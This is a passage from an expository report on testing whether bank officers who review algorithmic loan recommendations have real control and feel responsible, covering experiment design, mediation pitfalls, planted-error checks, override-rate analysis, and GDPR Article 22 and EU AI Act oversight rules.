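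Each person rates three files, so 280 people would produce 840 ratings. Someone who feels responsible for one file tends to feel responsible for the next, so these ratings aren't independent. If the correlation between a person's ratings is .5, the 840 ratings provide only as much information as 840 / (1 + 2 × 0.5) = 420 independent ones. Mixed-effects models account for this correlation, and *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used them in an experiment where 290 people each judged many texts. The model can also account for differences between files, although three files are too few to say much about loan files in general.

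A 2 × 2 × 2 experiment has three main effects, three two-way interactions and one three-way interaction. If none of these effects were real, testing all seven at the usual 5 per cent level would give about a 30 per cent chance of at least one significant result. The bank should choose one main hypothesis in advance, here that judging first raises felt responsibility, and test it at the 5 per cent level. For the other two main effects, it can require the smaller p-value to be below 0.025 and, if it is, the larger to be below 0.05. If all three parameters matter equally, the bank should divide the significance level by three and recruit about 350 people.

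### Why a measured mechanism proves little

If judging first does raise felt responsibility, the bank will want to know why. Researchers often use mediation analysis to answer this kind of question. They measure a possible intermediate cause, called the mediator, such as the feeling of control, and see how much of the effect disappears once they adjust for it.

Random assignment does not protect a mediation analysis from bias. Simonsohn (2022), in *Mediation Analysis is Counterintuitively Invalid*, imagines an experiment in which some students get weekly quizzes and do better in the exam, and the analysis tests whether the quizzes worked by making them study more. Suppose two students each studied 28 hours, but only one had quizzes. The one without quizzes had less reason to study that much, so she probably loves maths, and people who love maths do better for other reasons as well. Among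 students with equal hours, the quizzes will therefore seem to help less than they did, and the analysis will attribute too much of their effect to studying. In Simonsohn's simulation, the analysis attributed the entire effect to a mediator that carried none of it.

Conscientious people at the loan desk may report both more control and more responsibility. This alone could make it look as if judging first works by giving people more control. The analysis of autonomy in the imagined lending teams has the same weakness.

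Liu and Li's results show that mediation models provide little evidence about the order of effects. They first assumed that AI involvement reduces psychological ownership (whether the decision seems to be the reviewer's own), which then reduces control and finally responsibility. Paths that began with ownership accounted for 80 per cent of the indirect association between the moderate and low versions. When they put control first, paths that began with control accounted for 82 per cent. Both models explained 53.7 per cent of the variation in responsibility, so the data gave no reason to prefer either. Liu and Li treat both as exploratory.

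To test whether control explains the effect of judging first, the bank has to vary control. It could tell a random half of participants, truthfully, that their decision is final, and the other half that it counts only one time in four. If judging first has its effect only when the decision is final, control becomes a more convincing explanation, but detecting this interaction needs the larger sample. *The Failings of Conventional Mediation Analysis and a Design-Based Alternative* (Bullock and Green, 2021) suggests a different design, in which several treatments change the mediator, here felt control, by different amounts. The bank could make the participant's decision count 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the time and see whether felt responsibility rises along with felt control. Even this design fails if the treatments also affect responsibility in another way, for example by making people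 read more carefully.

### What would count against the hypothesis

"Judging first affects responsibility" is hard to refute, because any difference in either direction would fit it. "Judging first raises felt responsibility by at least 0.35 standard deviations" can be wrong. The bank should write down in advance what it will conclude from each result. With 35 people in each of the eight groups, or 280 in all, the limits are as follows:

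| Estimated effect of judging first | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Above 0.23 | Judging first raises felt responsibility |
| 0.15 to 0.23 | Unresolved: the data fit both no effect and an effect of 0.35 |
| Below 0.15 | An increase as large as 0.35 is unlikely, so the hypothesis fails |
| Below −0.23 | Judging first lowers felt responsibility |

The 0.15 limit comes from a 90 per cent confidence interval, which extends about 0.20 either side of the estimate. If the true effect is 0.35, the experiment has an 83 per cent chance of finding it. If the true effect is zero, the experiment has a 90 per cent chance of ruling out an increase of 0.35. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* excluded 30 of its 320 recruits, so the bank should recruit about 310.

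Even if the hypothesis is right, judging first could still be a bad process design. If felt responsibility rose only for the twelfth file, judging first would make people feel answerable for an error nobody could have seen. If ratings rose for the fourth and eighth files but participants caught no more of the errors there, the bank's officers would worry more without protecting applicants any better.

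A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected an effect. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) compared a standard panel of AI advisers with one that had faces, names and a conversational tone, and found no significant difference in how accurately people decided. But each task had only about 30 people in the human-like group, and the comparison data came from an earlier study. With groups of that size, researchers could expect to detect only differences of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

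The participants may also not have noticed the change. After the ratings, the bank should ask them what the screen called the system and whether they had enough time to read the payslip. It should not exclude those who forgot the label, because their group could have affected whether they remembered it. If hardly anyone remembers it, the experiment has tested a weak version of the label, and a name that appears on every letter for a year might have a different effect. Wang and Baiocchi similarly argue that an algorithm's help may fail because of how the screen delivers it.

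Finally, the measure might be unable to detect a change. The bank can check this with a ninth group of 35 people who can choose only the decision the system recommends. In *Don't blame me*, the number of options accounted for roughly a third of the variation in people's ranked responsibility ratings, nearly all of it due to the group with a single option. If the ninth group reports feeling as responsible as the other groups, the problem is probably in the questions or the task, and the bank should fix it before drawing conclusions about the order of judgement.

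## Checking a process that is already running

An experiment on invented files can help the bank choose a design, but it can't show how the design works a year later, when the officers are used to the system and the queue has grown. To find out, the bank has to compare how responsible its officers feel with what they can actually do.

### Feeling without control, and control without feeling

An officer may feel more or less responsible for decisions than her control over them warrants. If she feels responsible for refusals she couldn't have prevented, she readily accepts blame for them, which makes her an ideal moral crumple zone (a person blamed for a system's failures despite having little control over them). Applicants suffer if she could have stopped a wrong refusal but regards every decision as the system's.

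| Where to look | Feeling responsible without control | Control without feeling responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Records | She uses all the time she has and still misses errors, or her manager reverses her overrides | She signs within seconds although she has minutes, and leaves the reason blank |
| Interviews | "I should have caught it", but she can't say how | "The system decides", but she can say exactly where the error was visible |
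| Survey | High felt responsibility | Low felt responsibility |

The survey row alone doesn't reveal a mismatch. An officer who says "I only sign" may be describing her job correctly, in which case the bank's process is badly designed but her view of it is accurate. Interviewers should therefore pick one real refusal letter and ask what she would have needed to see to stop it, and where she would have found that information.

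Two public scandals resemble the two kinds. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes how Polish job centres used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories of support. Advisers were formally allowed to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. According to the EDPS, staff in Australia's Robodebt scheme had the power and understanding to stop faulty debt notices, but many processed them without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. Neither account includes a measure of how responsible the staff felt, so the cases illustrate the control side of the mismatch better than the side concerning felt responsibility.

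### Five checks, in order

The first two checks need little more than the log, so the bank can start with them. The survey comes last because the answers are hard to interpret until the bank knows how much control its officers have.

**Override rate against error rate.** Suppose the system errs in 8 per cent of cases and the officer overrules it in 1 per cent. In 1,000 files there are 80 wrong recommendations and 10 overrides. Even if every override is right, 70 errors pass, which is seven in eight. In general:

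Share of errors that pass ≥ 1 − (override rate / error rate)

The true share can only be higher. If six of the ten overrides are right and four are wrong, the officer lets 74 of the system's errors through and adds four of her own, so the bank ends up with 78 wrong decisions instead of 80.

A high override rate is weak evidence of careful review. An officer who overrules the recommendation on 80 of 1,000 files (8 per cent) could be correcting all 80 errors or reversing 80 sound recommendations, which would double the number of wrong decisions. To tell which, the bank has to check the files she overruled.

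The bank also needs to know the system's error rate. Loan defaults can't show this for refused applicants, who have no loan to default on. Experienced staff can recheck a random sample of files against the documents, without seeing the recommendation or the officer's decision. If they find 40 errors in 500 files, the true rate is probably between 6 and 11 per cent. Even if it is 6 per cent, an officer who overrules 1 per cent of recommendations accepts at least five in six of the system's errors.

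If the officer overruled 1 per cent of refusals and 1 per cent of approvals, her share of the outcomes under Douer and Meyer's model would be only about 0.08. But this share is based on what she did, so it can't distinguish an officer who has no control from one who has control but doesn't use it.

**Time per case.** The bank should compare the time officers spend on recommended refusals with the time a proper check takes. It should look at the whole distribution, because an average of six minutes could come from many files signed in 20 seconds and a few left open over lunch. An officer who regularly signs faster than anyone could read a payslip can't be checking it. A long time is weaker evidence that she is checking, as Cymek and colleagues' circuit-board experiment showed.

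**Planted errors.** The bank should plant errors in the ordinary queue, and also give officers a separate set of files with plenty of time and a warning that some contain errors. Comparing the two results helps to locate the problem:

- If an officer finds the errors in the separate set but misses them in the queue, and she used all her time there, she probably needs more time.
- If she misses them in the queue with time to spare, she had control and didn't use it.
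- If she misses them in both, she lacks the information or the skill, and more time alone won't help.

Small samples can be misleading here too. An officer who catches 30 of 50 planted errors could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 46 to 72 per cent. The bank also has to withdraw each planted file before a letter goes out.

A reviewer should read a sample of the reasons staff recorded, both for agreeing with the system's recommendation and for overriding it, and look for blanks, copied phrases and reasons that would fit any file. "Payslip covers two weeks, applicant confirmed by phone" shows that someone checked, while "Risk too high" only repeats the score.

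Requiring reasons only for overrides can discourage staff from overriding. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, cites research on the Polish job centres. A trainer there had warned staff not to correct the algorithm's profiles because the ministry would check and they would "have to explain themselves". The authority also warns that monitoring in general can make people less willing to question an algorithm. The bank should therefore tell officers what it records and why.

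**A short survey.** The officer can rate the eight statements from the bank's minimum set of measures, and the bank then compares her ratings with the results of the other four checks. If she scores 6 out of 7 for felt responsibility but catches hardly any errors even in the separate set, she feels responsible without having control. If she scores 2 but catches nearly all the errors in that set, she has control but feels little responsibility. Her rating of "I could have changed this decision" shows whether she is aware of the mismatch.

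### When the reviewer makes decisions worse

Reviewers don't necessarily correct the largest errors first, even though those are the ones a bank most wants its officers to catch. Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova ran an experiment in 2021 with 292 students at ETH, a technical university in Zurich, and summarised it in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on Oxford Law Blogs. The students read short profiles of other people and predicted how well each had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from earlier human participants. Sele and Chugunova chose human estimates that nearly matched the model's, and told the students that both sources were equally accurate on average.

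When students had to accept the advice unchanged, they chose the algorithm over the human 66 per cent of the time. When they could adjust it, this rose by 7 percentage points, and they were more confident in their predictions. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust advice with large errors than advice with small errors, and made smaller changes when they did. This happened with both the algorithm's advice and the human's.

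The students had little chance of recognising a large error, because the advice was furthest off when someone had scored very differently from what their profile suggested, and the students had only the profile. This doesn't fully explain why they adjusted large errors less often than small ones, but it limits how far the result applies to the loan desk. An officer who can open a payslip or phone the applicant has evidence that the students lacked.

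To find out whether its officers use that evidence, the bank should plant errors of different sizes and compare the final decisions with those the system would have made alone.

### Observers do not correct the mismatch

Managers, auditors or the public may not notice when someone had no real chance to prevent a bad result, so they may not blame that person any less. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, tested this with 250 people. Each read one of five stories about a car that had driven itself successfully for a long time, then met a situation it couldn't handle and asked the driver to take over at once. The driver failed and the car crashed. The driver had been watching the road in one story, and in the others was looking for a podcast, reading the news, wondering about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

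Participants rated distracted drivers as less aware of the situation than attentive ones, by about 31 points on a 100-point scale, and linked lower awareness to a lower ability to take control. But their ratings of the driver's ability weren't significantly related to how much they blamed the driver. They held the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and about 56 points more responsible than its manufacturer, and these gaps didn't shrink when the driver was less able to act.

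Some of this blame is reasonable, because a driver who decides to read the news has chosen to become less able to respond. That reason doesn't apply to a driver whose mind wandered during a long, monotonous task, yet participants blamed both about equally. The comparison between short and long distractions is less reliable, because the published description of the long daydream also says it lasted "a few seconds".

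These are judgements of fictional drivers, but they suggest that explaining the officer's working conditions to her manager may not protect her from blame, even if he accepts that she had four minutes. That is a good reason to state in writing, as the role description does, who is accountable for errors she couldn't have found.

### When a human signature does not count

The same checks matter legally. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law, generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A bank might think this rule doesn't apply to its decisions as long as someone signs them.

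Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control?*, offers seven criteria for recognising quasi-automation, in which the person is only a rubber stamp:

| Criterion | Sign of quasi-automation | Question for the loan desk |
|---|---|---|
| Time | The person has little time for the task | Can she finish a proper check before the next file is due? |
| Qualification | The person isn't qualified for it | Could she decide the case without the system? |
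| Liability | The person bears heavy legal liability if it fails | Would she or the bank pay for a wrongful refusal? |
| Support | The person gets little help with demanding work | Whom can she ask about a difficult file? |
| Adaptation | The person has to adapt to the system | Must she force seasonal income into a monthly field? |
| Information | The person lacks relevant information | Can she see the documents and phone the applicant? |
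| Agency | The person can't change the decision, or hardly ever does | How do her overrides compare with the system's errors? |

Liability is the least obvious of these criteria. Wagner argues that the more liability an organisation assigns to an operator, the more likely the operator is there to absorb it. His example is border police who search passengers selected by an algorithm. He argues that in practice they have to follow its suggestions, partly because each search also tests the algorithm, but they are personally liable for mistakes while the software's developers are not. Heavy liability alone doesn't show that an operator is a rubber stamp, since surgeons also bear it and make their own decisions.

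Under the agency criterion, Wagner expects people to change decisions regularly, but an officer who rarely disagrees with a system that errs once in 1,000 files may be doing her job perfectly. He sets no thresholds for any of the seven criteria, so the bank has to set them.

Wagner wanted the rules for full automation to also cover quasi-automation. The EU's Court of Justice has since moved in that direction in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A decision that depends mainly on an automatically generated probability score counts as automated under Article 22 even if a person takes the final step, according to a document from the Dutch senate (Eerste Kamer, 2025). A bank may therefore still fall under the rule if its officer signs each decision but overrules 1 per cent of the recommendations based on a credit score.

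The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, published draft guidance on human review of algorithmic decisions for consultation in March 2025 and announced the final version that July in *Better decision-making with AI*. The guidance covers people, technology and design, process, and governance. The draft consists mainly of questions, such as whether assessors have information that the algorithm lacks and whether they suffer for going against it. It sets no minimum review time, since that depends on the decision, and treats the override rate as a starting point for investigation. It also recommends planting errors, which it calls mystery shopping. Digital Policy Alert (2025) confirms that the final version includes monitoring of override rates.

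The authority soon applied the guidance to the Dutch tax administration, which uses more than 100 tools to select tax returns and other cases for attention. The administration reported human intervention for over three-quarters of these tools, according to *Bijlagen bij brief van 8 augustus 2025*, an annex to a letter from the authority. The authority told it to find out whether that intervention was meaningful. For intervention to be meaningful, staff need all the relevant data, enough training to decide, and the ability and willingness to go against the algorithm. If time pressure or an unclear system prevents this, the decision may still count as solely automated.

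Britain has a similar problem. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the country's data-protection regulator reported in March 2026 that the more than 30 employers it had been in contact with often relied solely on automated recruitment tools without effective human oversight.

### Why compliance is hard to test

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, discuss how auditors might test the oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires. One option is a checklist to confirm that the officer has attended training on overreliance and that the screen has a stop button. This is easy to do, but an officer could pass every item and never stop a wrong refusal.

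The other option is to test whether overseers detect and correct errors. That takes staff who know how to run such studies, and the results may not carry over to another workplace. It is also unclear how often to repeat the test, and whether to repeat it after a software update or a change of personnel.

Both methods are hard to apply to requirements that have no agreed right answer. Fairness, for example, has several definitions that a system can't satisfy all at once, so an auditor can't simply count how many unfair recommendations an officer caught. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant, and an organisation can always argue afterwards that its own was the best possible.

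One proposal is to combine the methods, using an empirical test where the checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can give a clear result that is wrong. The bank would do better to run a small planted-error test every time and use the checklist to find out why officers failed it. It should repeat the test whenever the supplier changes the model. Planted errors suit faults with a definite answer, such as a misread income, but they can't show whether the risk threshold is fair.

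### What to change

| Sign | Change |
|---|---|
| Overrides are far below the error rate | Show the officer the evidence that could contradict the recommendation, and stop penalising sound overrides |
| Many overrides are wrong | Limit her review to faults she can recognise, and show her which overrides were mistaken |
| She uses all her time and still misses errors that she finds in the separate set | Lower the target or send her fewer files |
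| She misses errors with time to spare | Add files that she must decide without the system, and show her what earlier corrections achieved |
| She misses errors even with plenty of time | Provide better information or training. If neither helps, remove the step |
| Reasons are blank or identical | Replace the open box with a specific question, such as which period the payslip covers |
| She feels responsible but has no control | Give her the missing time or authority, or tell her in writing that the bank answers for the result |
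| She has control but doesn't feel responsible | Define the part of the decision that is hers, and let her see its effect on applicants |

Removing the human step would make little difference to accuracy in the example above, where the officer's review reduced wrong decisions from 80 to 78 in 1,000 files. At four minutes a file, that took about 67 hours. If better conditions don't improve the result, keeping her there mostly gives the bank someone to blame. According to the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' summary, *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025), people who responded to the Dutch consultation warned that involving individual assessors can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold to account, even though errors often result from wider choices. One respondent proposed that larger organisations appoint a senior person who is responsible for the whole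 process.

Wagner points to aviation for a way to divide responsibility between staff and organisation. European aviation rules call for a "just culture", in which front-line staff aren't punished for actions in keeping with their experience and training, but gross negligence and wilful violations remain unacceptable. Under this approach, the bank itself would compensate a wrongly refused applicant and correct the process, but it would still discipline an officer who had time to read the files and signed them without opening them.

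If refusals no longer went through the officer, they would be solely automated, so the bank would need one of Article 22's exceptions, such as the applicant's explicit consent. Under that exception, it must also let applicants ask for a person to intervene. The officer could then spend her day on contested refusals. She would have enough time for each, and the applicant could tell her what the system got wrong. Applicants who don't know they can object, or don't dare to, would get no human check, so the bank should also have her review a random sample of uncontested refusals.
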